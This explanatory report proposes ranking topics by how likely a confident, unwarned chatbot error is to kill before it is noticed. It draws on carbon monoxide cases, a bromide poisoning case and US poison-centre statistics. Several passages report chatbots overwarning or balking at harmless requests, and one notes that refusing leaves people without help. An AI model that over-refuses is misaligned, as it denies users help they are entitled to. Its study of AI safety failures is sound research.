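# Ranking topics by how likely a wrong AI answer is to kill before the user notices

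## What makes a wrong answer deadly before anyone notices

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns of language from a large body of text and answers questions in ordinary sentences. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models, and Google shows AI-written summaries with its search results. People ask these systems about recipes, computer code, medicines and heaters, and some of the answers are wrong. Most wrong answers waste a few minutes or cause a little embarrassment, but a small number can kill, and the worst of those kill before the person who asked has reason to suspect a mistake. Ranking topics by that danger means asking how often questions on each topic could lead to such an answer, and what would stop the answer from doing harm.

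"Hallucination" is the usual word for an AI answer that reads well but is unsupported. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability in systems built on language models, notes that readers can't reliably judge the evidence from the tone, because a model may hedge a well-supported claim and assert a poorly supported one. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) says the fluent, human-like wording makes these errors particularly hard for users to detect. The kind that matters most for a ranking is the **confident error**: a wrong answer stated as fact, with nothing in it that would make a reader doubt it. Doubt is hard to count, so researchers need a stricter measure. An **unwarned error** is a wrong answer that contains no caution, no request for more information and no advice to check.

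### From a question to a death

Suppose a winter storm cuts the power to a house. The owner has a petrol generator, doesn't want to put it out in the snow, and asks a chatbot whether it can run in the garage with the door open. The chatbot says yes, as long as the door stays open.

An answer that says a generator can safely run in a garage with the door open is wrong. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, tells people never to run a generator in a garage. Open doors and windows do not let in enough air to stop carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas in the exhaust, from building up to lethal levels (CPSC, 2025). The generator belongs outdoors, at least 20 feet from the house.

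The chatbot's reply includes no warning, and the owner believes it because an open door sounds like ventilation. Accepting an AI system's wrong answer is called **overreliance**, a word that can suggest laziness, but a careful owner could make the same mistake. One who looked for a second opinion might find the UK Health Security Agency's *How to protect your home and family from the invisible danger* (2025), which would seem to confirm the error because it advises people who run generators in a garage or shed to keep a window or door open.

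Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, and a petrol engine may give off no irritating smoke even while it produces a great deal of the gas. Topping (2025), in *Non-Fire Carbon Monoxide Deaths Associated with the Use of Consumer Products*, describes its effects on the body. The gas binds to haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in blood, about 250 times as strongly as oxygen does. A healthy person generally feels nothing while the gas occupies less than 10% of the haemoglobin. Higher levels cause headache, nausea and muddled thinking, which makes it harder to work out what is wrong. Above 20%, a person can lose consciousness and die, though deaths of healthy adults typically take more than 50%. Engine exhaust can raise the level so fast that people collapse before they can leave.

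A wrong answer kills when someone asks a question, the answer is wrong and carries no warning, the person believes it and acts on it, nobody catches the mistake in time, and the injury is fatal. The death can be prevented at any of these steps. In the generator case, the chatbot might have given the right answer, or added that the house needs a carbon monoxide alarm. The owner might have read the label on the generator, or run out of petrol. An alarm might have sounded, although only 46% of English homes had one in 2020, according to the UK Health Security Agency. A neighbour might have found the family while treatment could still help. The generator might also have shut off. CPSC estimates that models certified to the two latest safety standards, which include an automatic shut-off, reduce carbon monoxide deaths by 87% and 100%.

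One break is enough to prevent the death, so a topic is dangerous only when every link tends to hold. A model can be hopeless on a subject and hurt nobody if every reader spots the nonsense. It can also be right nearly always and still kill, if the rare error is invisible and people act on it. (The same reasoning later yields a formula, because chances that must all come true multiply.)

Topping estimates that generators were involved in 102 of the 204 accidental carbon monoxide deaths linked to consumer products in the United States in 2021. Those people died before ChatGPT existed. The figure measures the hazard that a wrong answer would increase, not how many deaths AI has caused.

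### A real case in which the last link broke

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk treated a 60-year-old man for bromide poisoning and described his case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide he bought online. He ate it for three months. He came to an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the upper limit of normal is 7.3. He had noticed acne, tiredness, poor sleep and slight unsteadiness, but had not connected them with the salt. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered, because bromide poisoning can be reversed once a person stops taking it and gets treatment.

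The case is weaker evidence about the chatbot than its fame suggests, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They suspect that the text about swapping chloride for bromide concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the reply included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Anyone counting unwarned errors has to decide whether "context matters" is a warning. It probably would not have helped a man who already thought he was asking about food.

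Warnings outside the answer don't help much either. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes OpenAI's service terms, which tell users of its healthcare product to always verify what it provides, but few people with a question about salt will have read those terms.

Newer systems do better on this question. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth asked four chatbots the question in October 2026, and none made the same mistake. The problem was now what their answers left out. A ranking based on famous failures would go out of date with each new model, which is a good reason to rank topics instead.

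### How deadly, how detectable, how soon

Three properties decide how well the chain holds once a wrong answer exists.

An error's deadliness is the likelihood that a person will die after acting on it. For poisons and accidents, a starting figure is the **case fatality**, which is deaths divided by recorded cases of a given poisoning or accident. However, the cases that poison centres count are **exposures**, meaning reported contacts with a substance, whether or not they caused illness. A toddler licking a bar of soap counts as an exposure. Where no records exist, experts can grade the likely harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated the harm from wrong medical steps on a World Health Organization scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and death.

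**Lay detectability** is the share of people without training in a topic who notice that an answer is wrong before they act on it. Noticing afterwards can still save a life if there is enough time. The **time to harm** is the time between acting on a wrong answer and the first serious injury. The **rescue window** is the period after acting when treatment or a change of course can still prevent death or lasting injury. Both may last only minutes in the generator case, whereas the man who ate bromide had months.

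None of these properties predicts the others. For example, people would taste the mistake in a soup recipe with ten times too much salt, and it wouldn't kill them. Advice to climb over a live wire could kill at once, but most adults would refuse to follow it.

Errors in code are often easy to notice because the code fails when someone runs it, but some stay hidden. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) describe a graduate student they interviewed whose graph stayed the same whatever data went in. ChatGPT had written a function that generated the results the student hoped to see, and the student had accepted it without noticing. The error was nearly undetectable, but it caused no physical harm. Another student asked for a recipe using only what was in the kitchen, got suggestions for extra groceries three times in a row, and noticed the problem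 each time.

A wrong instruction about a gas heater is hard to notice and deadly. Topping attributes roughly 20 American deaths in 2021 to unvented portable propane heaters, which manufacturers intend for camping and other temporary spaces. A badly ventilated gas appliance can give off lethal amounts of carbon monoxide with no irritating fumes, and the early symptoms resemble flu closely enough to mislead victims and doctors. The NHS's *Carbon monoxide poisoning* (2017) explains that the symptoms may come and go, and may ease when the person goes outside. A generator gives off the same gas, but the timing can be quite different with a heater. Someone could feel ill for days, blame a virus and never think of the heater.

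Users seem to draw a similar line. Viana and colleagues held hour-long interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025. Hallucinations came up in 35 of the interviews, and students treated them as routine, checking the answer, rephrasing the question and trying again. Twenty students described harm, which the researchers define as output that could do tangible damage to someone's work, physical safety or professional standing if acted upon. One student who asked about sterilising laboratory specimens was advised to put ethanol on live frogs, which would have killed the frogs. Rephrasing a question can fix a failed answer, but it can't undo that kind of harm. Harmful answers made students wonder whether they should have asked at all, not just whether to check the next answer.

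The study is better evidence for the distinction than for any particular number. The researchers drew many of their categories from pilot interviews, so they may have created part of the separation themselves. They also count damaged careers as harm. The participants were unusually careful, with 31 describing how they checked answers somewhere other than a language model, and the student in the frog example already knew about frogs. Harm came up with 16 of the 21 native English speakers but only 4 of the 15 others, and the counts don't show whether the second group met fewer harmful answers or recognised fewer.

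### Accident and misuse

All of these people asked in good faith. Misuse, where the user wants to do harm and the AI system is a tool for it, calls for nearly the opposite protection. A wrong answer about which garden plants are toxic endangers a parent who asks, while a correct answer to a poisoner endangers the victim.

Refusing to answer may stop the poisoner, but it also leaves the parent without help, which can be harmful. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested AI systems on medical consultation cases and compared them with a hypothetical adviser that always recommended doing nothing. That advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, while the worst real model made potentially severe errors in 24.6%.

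A ranking of deadly wrong answers concerns accidents only. Accident statistics often make the same cut: Topping's estimates exclude suicides and other intentional deaths.

### Red-teaming, and why average scores mislead

In **red-teaming**, people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the fault. A tester picks a topic, writes questions, reads the replies and records the bad ones. The developer then retrains the model or adds a filter, and the tester tries again. To find misuse, the tester poses as a malicious user and tries to trick the model into helping. Finding accidental harm requires asking plain questions, as an ordinary user would, and knowing the subject well enough to recognize a wrong answer. For example, a tester posing as someone with a cold house has to know enough about generators to see that a friendly, fluent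 reply is wrong. Testers have limited time, so someone must choose which topics they test.

Developers have to choose which topics get a warning, because too many warnings also do harm. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, describes French poison centres overwhelmed since Google introduced its AI summaries on 23 July. People called about yogurt one day past its date, or a slug in the salad. Calls to the Marseille centre recently ran 140% above normal, and that centre has a single line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. The link to AI rests on timing and on what callers said, but at the Paris centre at least half of them mentioned consulting Google or a chatbot. If centres log such calls as exposures, the calls will also lower case fatality without making any substance safer.

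Models can also warn about the wrong things. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested models on everyday situations shown in pictures and text. They missed real dangers and balked at harmless requests, sometimes because of a single alarming word.

Average accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, does little to identify deadly errors. Suppose two models each score 95% on a test of 1,000 questions. One makes all 50 of its mistakes on film casts and football scores, while the other makes 45 of that kind and five about running engines indoors. A third model with ten mistakes, all about running engines indoors, would score 99% and could be the most dangerous of the three.

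The choice of questions matters as much as their number. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses pairs of questions that differ by one word, such as whether it is all right to leave something lit while I "read" or "sleep". A model that approves everything would get full marks on a test with only the safe wording.

Even tests designed around harm can miss it. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarizes a study in which Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which leave nothing in the text for a layperson to notice. Graders also miss errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) examined how well HealthBench, a medical test that scores answers against written criteria, detected different types of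 error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 for answers that understated how urgently a patient needed care and 0.54 for wrong doses.

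## Drawing up the list of topics to rank

The obvious topic headings, such as "health", are too broad to score for danger. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, and more than 40 million people a day ask about it. That category includes 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance. A wrong answer about an insurance claim can cost someone a lot of money but is unlikely to lead to a death.

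A broad topic such as "health" can hide the dangerous questions within it. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 health questions ask how much medicine to take, and that one in ten of the answers to those could kill, but no other health answers could. The rate across all health questions is then one in 1,000. A developer who saw only that figure might put a mild disclaimer on every answer and do nothing special about doses. "Outdoors" is also too broad, because it groups choosing a tent with eating wild mushrooms.

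### A question and the action it leads to

A better unit is a type of question paired with the action it leads to, such as "Is this mushroom edible?" with eating the mushroom, or "How much can I give my child?" with pouring out a dose.

Each topic has to include the reader's action because the same words can be harmless or deadly depending on what the reader does next. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide may have been following text that was sound advice for cleaning. Including the action also makes it easier to find evidence, since poison centres and coroners count people who swallowed or inhaled something, but nobody counts deaths under a heading as broad as "outdoors". It makes testing easier too, because a tester can write twenty versions of a question about a child's dose but would struggle to write a fair sample of questions about "health".

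The list should include the question "Is this symptom serious?", paired with the decision to wait, because doing nothing counts as an action. OpenAI tells the story of Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family put it down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned that it could be a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and possibly a stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, which confirmed the fear, and went to hospital. OpenAI chose this story because it ended well, but if ChatGPT had agreed with the family, she might have stayed at home.

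A workable rule is to split a topic when its parts would score very differently on deadliness, detectability or timing. Generators and gas heaters need separate entries because they can differ so much in timing, but two makes of generator can share one. If the list split topics too finely, such as by giving every brand of cough syrup its own entry, most of those entries would have no records.

### A short test for admission

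A candidate goes on the list if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Would a person without training plausibly ask a chatbot this?
2. Could that person act on the answer, or decide not to act, without a professional stepping in?
3. Could someone die because of a wrong answer that sounds reasonable?
4. Can an expert say what the right answer is, even if it is "don't do it"?

The garage generator passes all four questions. The advice to put ethanol on live frogs fails the third because only the frogs would have died. The fourth excludes topics researchers still dispute, because nobody can mark an answer wrong without knowing the right one.

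The test for including a topic should be easy to pass. Scoring a topic that turns out to be fairly safe wastes a few hours, but a topic left off the list won't be scored and probably won't be tested either.

### What people ask chatbots

Developers' usage figures are a natural source of candidate topics. OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures, called Signals. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines all 24 spreadsheets in the October 2026 release, which covers a million messages a month. "Practical guidance" accounted for 28.1% of messages in September 2026, up from 26.1% in July 2024, and has been the largest category every month since March 2025. Messages about work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the two years. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users and that, outside work, they mostly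 ask for information or clarification.

People increasingly bring ChatGPT everyday questions that could go on the list, but the figures can't show which ones. A language model assigns each message one of 23 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. One of these topics, practical guidance, includes how-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, and health and fitness, so a question about running a generator in the garage would be grouped with a request for help with algebra homework.

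As Rijo notes, OpenAI's sample also excludes accounts with a declared age under 18, people who have deleted their accounts and people who don't let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage, so it misses a nurse or an electrician who asks through an employer's account. These data also don't cover Google's AI summaries, which appear to people who only meant to search. Far fewer people ask about wild mushrooms on a given day than ask for an email to be rewritten, but a rare question can still deserve a high place on the list.

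Some narrower figures are more useful. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that Americans sent over 40 million messages a week in October about healthcare for someone else. In those cases, the person who reads a wrong answer may not be the one it hurts, and a small child or a confused parent may be unable to say that something feels wrong.

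OpenAI also found that seven in ten American health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Those hours cover only nine of the 24 in a day, so a large share would fall outside them even if conversations were spread evenly. Still, a wrong answer at 11pm is harder to check with a family doctor, so the list should take into account what people ask at night.

### What people ask poison centres

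Poison centres hear from people worried about something they have already swallowed, inhaled or spilled. Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* lists the state service's most frequent "Is this bad?" questions, which concern mistakes with medicine doses, alcohol taken with prescription drugs, children who have swallowed household items, and contact with cleaning products, supplements, cannabis edibles or nicotine. The service also asks people to call after eating unidentified plants, berries or wild mushrooms.

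These questions are much closer to the right unit for ranking than "practical guidance" is. A parent who asks "My child ate..." mainly has to choose between waiting at home and getting help. Many of the calls turn out to be about harmless exposures, but in some of the others a falsely reassuring answer would delay treatment until it was too late, even though the chatbot did not cause the accident.

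Craig Smollin, medical director of the service's San Francisco division, told Lassen News that chatbots can explain what a substance is but can't safely evaluate an exposure. The risk depends on the person's age and weight, the dose, the timing and the exact product. Smollin's service would like people to call it instead, but the risk still depends on those details. A test question that leaves them out will show whether the chatbot asks for them.

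This source is biased because somebody has to be worried before they call a poison centre. A person who has just read that a mushroom is safe has no reason to call, so the calls will tend to miss the errors that people are least likely to notice. They also miss most dangers other than poisons, such as coming up too fast from a dive or touching a live wire. AI can also distort the calls, as it seems to have done in France.

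### Incident collections and the pull of the press

Two public collections record cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, most of them news articles. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects news stories automatically. Both cover harms of every kind, including faked videos and car crashes, so anyone looking for cases of deadly advice has to filter out the other cases.

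In practice, a death gets into either collection only if someone connects it with an AI system and, usually, a journalist then writes about it. If a man living alone dies of carbon monoxide poisoning after a chatbot tells him it's safe to run his generator in the garage, investigators will find the generator but may have no reason to check his phone.

Journalists are also more likely to report some deaths than others. A family poisoned by a mushroom that an app identified as edible is probably more likely to make the news than a toddler whose tired parents each gave a dose of the same syrup. Suppose that wrong answers on one topic kill two people a year and each death has a 50% chance of being reported, while wrong answers on another kill 40 and each death has a 1% chance. The first topic would average one report a year and the second 0.4. Anyone counting reports would conclude that deaths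 from the first were two and a half times as common, when they are one-twentieth as common.

Repetition makes this worse. The bromide case involved one man, but it has led to a medical paper, news stories and at least one retest of newer chatbots. Lassen News mentions the death of a California teenager who had relied on ChatGPT for drug advice, a case SFGATE had already reported. Merging the articles about one event into a single record, as in a careful database, corrects for the repetition but can't add the cases that no one reported.

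A single well-documented incident is enough to put a topic on the list, because it is good evidence that a certain kind of question can lead to serious harm, but it shouldn't affect the topic's score.

### An expert list made for hospitals

Experts can name dangers that have never made the news. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, publishes a list of ten health technology hazards every year. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* puts chatbot misuse first for 2026, ahead of sudden losses of computer systems and fake or substandard medical products. Impure water for sterilising instruments is tenth. ECRI draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests. Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard* also lists member surveys and literature reviews as sources.

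First place is strong support for worrying about chatbots, but the entry covers every medical question anyone might ask, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. In ECRI's best-known example, testers asked whether an electrosurgical return electrode, a pad that carries current away from the patient during an operation, could go over the shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said yes, which could have led to burns. Laypeople don't ask that at home, so the example fails the first question of the admission test.

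The list is aimed at hospitals and manufacturers, which shapes what it includes, but another of its entries suggests insulin dosing as a candidate topic. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* describes recalls of home diabetes equipment, including sensors that give falsely high glucose readings. A person with such a sensor might well ask a chatbot how much insulin to take for the reading it shows. Even if the chatbot did the calculation correctly, the dose could be dangerously high.

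ECRI tested systems closer to what the public uses. It deliberately chose general chatbots and left out those built for health, such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

### Two studies that chose their topics differently

*The risks of using ChatGPT to obtain common safety-related information and advice* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, Peden and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of ChatGPT on everyday safety questions. Between 22 and 31 January 2023, experts posing as members of the public asked the GPT-3.5 version whether something was safe and how to do it more safely. They generally asked each question once, and each expert judged the replies in their own field. The nine topics were phone use while driving, children near water, crowds, falls among older people, exercise in polluted air, distressed colleagues,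 burnout, privacy in fitness apps, and tiredness when operating heavy machinery.

To qualify, a topic had to be something a layperson could ask about and a safety concern that both the media and safety researchers had clearly identified. The first condition is sensible. The second introduces press bias, though the research requirement limits it. Neither condition requires that a wrong answer could kill, so the list includes data privacy as well as drowning.

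ChatGPT's replies varied in quality. On child drowning, it correctly named the under-fives as the group at highest risk, and its advice largely matched that of paediatricians. On crowd crushes, it told people to "keep moving forward", which has no evidence behind it and appears unsafe, and to stay upright, which is usually impossible in a crush. It also stated without qualification that using a phone at a red light is unsafe, which researchers still dispute. The experts concluded that relying on ChatGPT for safety advice carried potentially significant risks. The study is useful as a set of examples, but with so few questions and no common score, it can't show how often the errors occur or which topic is worst. The model it tested is also long out of date.

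The second study is larger and more systematic, but its topics are further from the ones a ranking needs. In February 2025, researchers tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok for an audit published in BMJ Open in 2026. They gave each chatbot ten prompts on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they wanted areas already prone to misinformation and wrote the prompts to push the models towards bad advice.

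Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots wrote confidently throughout, with few caveats, and refused to answer only twice.

"Problematic" covers answers that could plausibly steer a layperson towards a treatment that may not work, as well as answers that could cause harm. Advice to buy a useless supplement and advice to take a lethal dose would both count, so the result doesn't mean that half of all medical answers are dangerous. The researchers also say that their adversarial prompts may have overstated the problem.

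The choice of subjects matters as much as the definition. Misinformation is concentrated in subjects where people argue or have something to sell, but many deadly mistakes, such as running a generator in a garage, involve neither. The chatbots did worst on nutrition, where many bad answers would take months to do damage, and best on vaccines and cancer. One possible reason is that false claims about vaccines have attracted many published corrections, which the models have also learned. There may be no such corrections for dangerous questions that nobody argues about, and an audit of controversial subjects will miss those questions.

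## Estimating how deadly an error is from poison-centre and accident records

Poison-centre accident records give a first estimate of how deadly a wrong answer would be, because a gas does the same damage to the body whether or not a chatbot said it was safe. The estimate is the case fatality, which is deaths divided by the number of recorded cases, N. A careless choice of which deaths and cases to count can change the estimate a hundredfold.

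### How a case enters the US records

The National Poison Data System (NPDS) collects records from every poison centre in the United States. According to *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System (NPDS)* (Gummin, Mowry and colleagues, 2023), members of the public and health workers can phone a centre free at any hour, and a nurse or pharmacist with extra training in poisons usually answers. The call is an exposure case if someone has already come into contact with a substance, and an information request if nobody has. For example, a call asking whether a generator can go in the garage is an information request if the engine hasn't run yet.

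The specialist codes each exposure by substance, reason and outcome. The specialist picks the substance from a list of nearly 468,000 products, which the system sorts into 68 major categories such as household cleaning substances. The reason is "unintentional general" for a toddler who drinks window cleaner, "environmental" for contaminated air in a home, and "therapeutic error" for an accidental double dose of medicine. Intentional reasons include suspected suicide, abuse (taking something to get high) and misuse. The outcome runs from no effect through minor, moderate and major effects to death.

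Poison-centre staff call back about serious cases to learn the outcome. In 2022 they followed up 44.4% of human exposures. They closed about half of all cases without a follow-up because they expected a minor effect at most.

When a patient dies, a team of toxicologists grades how far the substance caused the death. The grades are undoubtedly responsible, probably responsible, contributory, probably not responsible, clearly not responsible, and unknown. Deaths given any of the first three grades count as "exposure-related". Centres also log "indirect" deaths, which they learn of only from a medical examiner or the news. Since 2010 the review team has left the grading of these deaths to the centre that reports them.

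### The 2024 totals and the trouble with one average

Devitt (2026), in *America's Poison Centers Annual Report Shows Rising Complexity in Poisoning Exposure Cases*, reports that US centres handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, of which 2,092,689 were human exposures. Most of the rest were information requests. goodhealth-blog's *What America's Poison Centers Learned in 2024* reports 2,809 deaths, of which reviewers judged 2,271 related to the exposure. A blog's summary is weak evidence for a national death count, although the share judged related, 81%, is the same as in the 2022 report.

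The 2,271 deaths among 2,092,689 exposures amount to about one death in 920 exposures. That rate is no use for ranking topics because it averages young children who tasted soap with adults who attempted suicide. According to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*, 77.8% of exposures were unintentional and 17.7% were intentional. A major effect or death followed 7.6% of intentional exposures but only 0.3% of unintentional ones.

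The 2022 tables from Gummin and colleagues give enough data to calculate the gap for deaths alone. The deaths below include only those that poison centres handled themselves and that reviewers judged to be related to the exposure.

| Reason for exposure, 2022 | Exposures | Related deaths | Exposures per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 2,064,875 | 1,491 | 1,400 |
| All intentional | 389,886 | 1,116 | 350 |
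| Intentional misuse only | 53,316 | 73 | 730 |
| All unintentional | 1,577,706 | 150 | 10,500 |
| Environmental only | 53,134 | 29 | 1,800 |
| Unintentional general only | 930,488 | 45 | 20,700 |

Using the average across all reasons for exposure would make accidents look more than seven times as deadly as they are in these records. The ranking concerns accidents, but dropping every intentional case would exclude some of the people it is meant to protect. America's Poison Centers' *Non-Member Data Request Form* defines an intentional exposure as a purposeful action that results in exposure. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide ate it on purpose, without understanding what it would do to him, and a specialist could reasonably have coded his case as intentional misuse.

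Many people who follow bad advice would also fit the description of intentional misuse. About one in 730 cases of intentional misuse was fatal, compared with one in 10,500 unintentional exposures, so including misuse could greatly change the estimate. The misuse group presumably also includes people who knew they were taking a risk. It would be sensible to exclude suspected suicides and abuse, then calculate the fatality rate with and without misuse and keep both figures.

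### Cleaning products against carbon monoxide

Household cleaning products were the second most common category in 2022, with 181,879 mentions across all ages. Fumes, gases and vapours, which include carbon monoxide, ranked 22nd with 41,036. A developer who ranked topics by volume would write warnings about cleaning products before warnings about carbon monoxide.

Young children offer a fairly clean comparison of deaths, because National Capital Poison Center classes 99.2% of exposures among under-sixes as unintentional. The next table uses the 2022 figures for that age group. The report lists only the 25 categories with the most exposures in young children. Fumes are not among them, so they accounted for at most 8,252 exposures, the number in the 25th category. The death counts include indirect reports and some deaths that reviewers did not attribute to the substance.

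| Category, children under six, 2022 | Exposures | Deaths | Exposures per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household cleaning products | 89,295 | 3 | 29,800 |
| Cosmetics and personal care | 82,354 | 2 | 41,200 |
| Plants | 28,605 | 0 | no deaths |
| Fumes, gases and vapours | at most 8,252 | 5 | at most 1,650 |

Fumes account for the fewest exposures but have the highest case fatality, which on these figures is at least 18 times that of cleaning products.

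Eight deaths are too few for a reliable estimate, because a single house fire or rescue could shift the result. Five years of data are more reliable. The National Capital Poison Center counted 52 deaths of young children involving fumes, gases or vapours between 2020 and 2024. Cleaning products did not make the top ten, so they were involved in nine deaths at most. If the 2022 exposure counts were typical of those years, fumes were at least 60 times as deadly per exposure as cleaning products.

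The category mixes carbon monoxide with other gases, so neither figure is for carbon monoxide alone. The table of reasons allows a rough check across all ages. Environmental exposures, which should include many carbon monoxide leaks at home, killed about one person in 1,800. Unintentional general exposures, which should cover most cases of swallowed cleaning products, killed one in 20,700. This difference, about elevenfold, is smaller but in the same direction.

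Some questions about cleaning products are still dangerous. Someone who asks whether they can mix bleach with an acidic toilet cleaner risks breathing chlorine, and the 2022 report describes two deaths from chlorine gas. The relevant record is the one for the gas, even though the user named only the cleaners. Matching records to the action rather than the product avoids underestimating the risk.

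The zero for plants needs care as well. Statisticians use a "rule of three" for such cases: if nobody died in N cases, the true fatality could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ N. For 28,605 exposures that is about one in 9,500, so the record can't rule out that plants are deadlier than cleaning products. "Plants" is also too broad. Most exposures involve houseplants and garden berries that do little harm, but the 2022 report also describes deaths from yew and oleander. (Mushrooms have their own category, and the same problem of a few deadly species among many harmless ones.)

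### Which way each fault pushes the estimate

A person who feels slightly sick after using a spray will often just open a window. These mild cases never reach the records, so N is too small and the estimated case fatality is too high.

Calls about minor exposures, by contrast, lower the estimate. Of the 1.58 million unintentional exposures in 2022, staff closed 63% without follow-up because they judged them harmless or nearly so. Leaving those out raises the case fatality from one in 10,500 to about one in 3,900. The higher rate is probably the better guide to how deadly a wrong answer is, because a toddler tends to spit out something that tastes bad, whereas an adult who has just read that something is edible may eat a plateful.

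People who die at once never call a poison centre, so the centres' records can greatly undercount deaths and make an error look less deadly than it is. In 2022 the centres recorded 190 related deaths from unintentional exposures of every kind, including indirect reports. Topping estimated that consumer products alone caused 204 accidental carbon monoxide deaths in 2021. Some accidental deaths may be recorded as having an unknown reason, but poison centres clearly hear about only a fraction of the people this gas kills. They also miss many deaths from fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Gummin and colleagues found that federal death records contained about ten times as many fentanyl deaths as NPDS had serious fentanyl cases.

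Indirect reports are supposed to fill this gap, but they do so very unevenly. One centre, in Phoenix, reported 795 of the country's 1,183 indirectly reported deaths in 2022. A substance that kills mostly in Arizona would therefore look more dangerous than an equally deadly one that kills mostly in Maine.

The centres also miss deaths when they lose track of patients. In 2022 staff could not follow up 45,102 unintentional exposures that they considered potentially toxic. If one in 300 of those exposures had been fatal, the number of accidental deaths would double.

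The centres also get many of their cases from hospitals, which raises the apparent death rate because hospitals tend to phone about patients who are already ill. Health facilities accounted for 24% of cases in 2024, according to Devitt. The effect is stronger in a register that takes only such patients, which Culbreth and colleagues describe in the *Toxicology Investigators Consortium 2024 Annual Report*. Specialist doctors at 67 hospitals entered 8,868 poisoned patients, of whom 107 (1.2%) died, about nine times the share of NPDS exposures that ended in death in the same year. Both figures can be right, but if a ranking took one topic's fatality from the hospital register and another's from NPDS, the gap between the topics would mostly reflect the difference between the registers.

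The worst fault of poison-centre records as a guide to confident errors is that callers already suspect a problem. They get advice, and many of the sickest patients get treatment. Devitt reports that doctors used ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, in 217 poisoning cases in 2024. This presumably saved some patients who would have died at home. The case fatality rate in the records is therefore closer to the chance of dying after someone has noticed the mistake, and the chance is likely to be higher when nobody notices.

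Finally, callers can be wrong about what they swallowed and how much. America's Poison Centers requires anyone who publishes its data to state that the records are self-reported and that the organisation can't fully verify them. These mistakes can make an estimate of deadliness too high or too low.

Several of these faults are larger than the differences between neighbouring topics, so two or three significant figures would be false precision. It would be more honest to round each estimate to the nearest power of ten and note whether it is likely to be too high or too low. For an environmental exposure such as carbon monoxide, the entry might read "about one in 1,000, probably higher if nobody notices".

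### A second country, and a count from death certificates

One country's records could reflect its own habits, such as who tends to phone, but Irish figures suggest that the American mix of calls is fairly typical. Ireland's National Poisons Information Centre (2025) took 6,516 enquiries about accidental poisonings in 2024, 2,351 about errors with medicines, 1,236 about intentional overdoses and 250 about recreational drug use. Accidents and medicine errors make up 86% of those four groups. In the United States, unintentional cases make up 81% of cases coded as either unintentional or intentional.

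The summary of the Irish report doesn't count deaths, so it can be used to test a ranking by number of cases but not by case fatality. Deaths in a small country would probably be too few for that anyway, because at the American rate of one death in 10,500 unintentional exposures, Ireland's 8,867 accidents and medicine errors would produce about one death a year.

Death certificates include poisonings that nobody reported to a poison centre. The National Safety Council, an American nonprofit that compiles accident statistics, counts 75,761 preventable poisoning deaths in 2024, 27 times the number in NPDS. Drugs caused 96% of them, and more than two thirds of the drug deaths involved opioids. That leaves about 3,000 deaths, of which alcohol probably accounts for 1,958. Gases, cleaning products, pesticides, plants and everything else would then account for only about 1,000. A developer who ranked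 "poisons" high because of the total would be reacting mainly to drug overdoses.

Children aged five and under account for 40% of exposures in poison-centre records, but the National Safety Council finds that adults make up 99% of poisoning deaths. Ranking topics by number of exposures would therefore give too much weight to substances that young children can reach.

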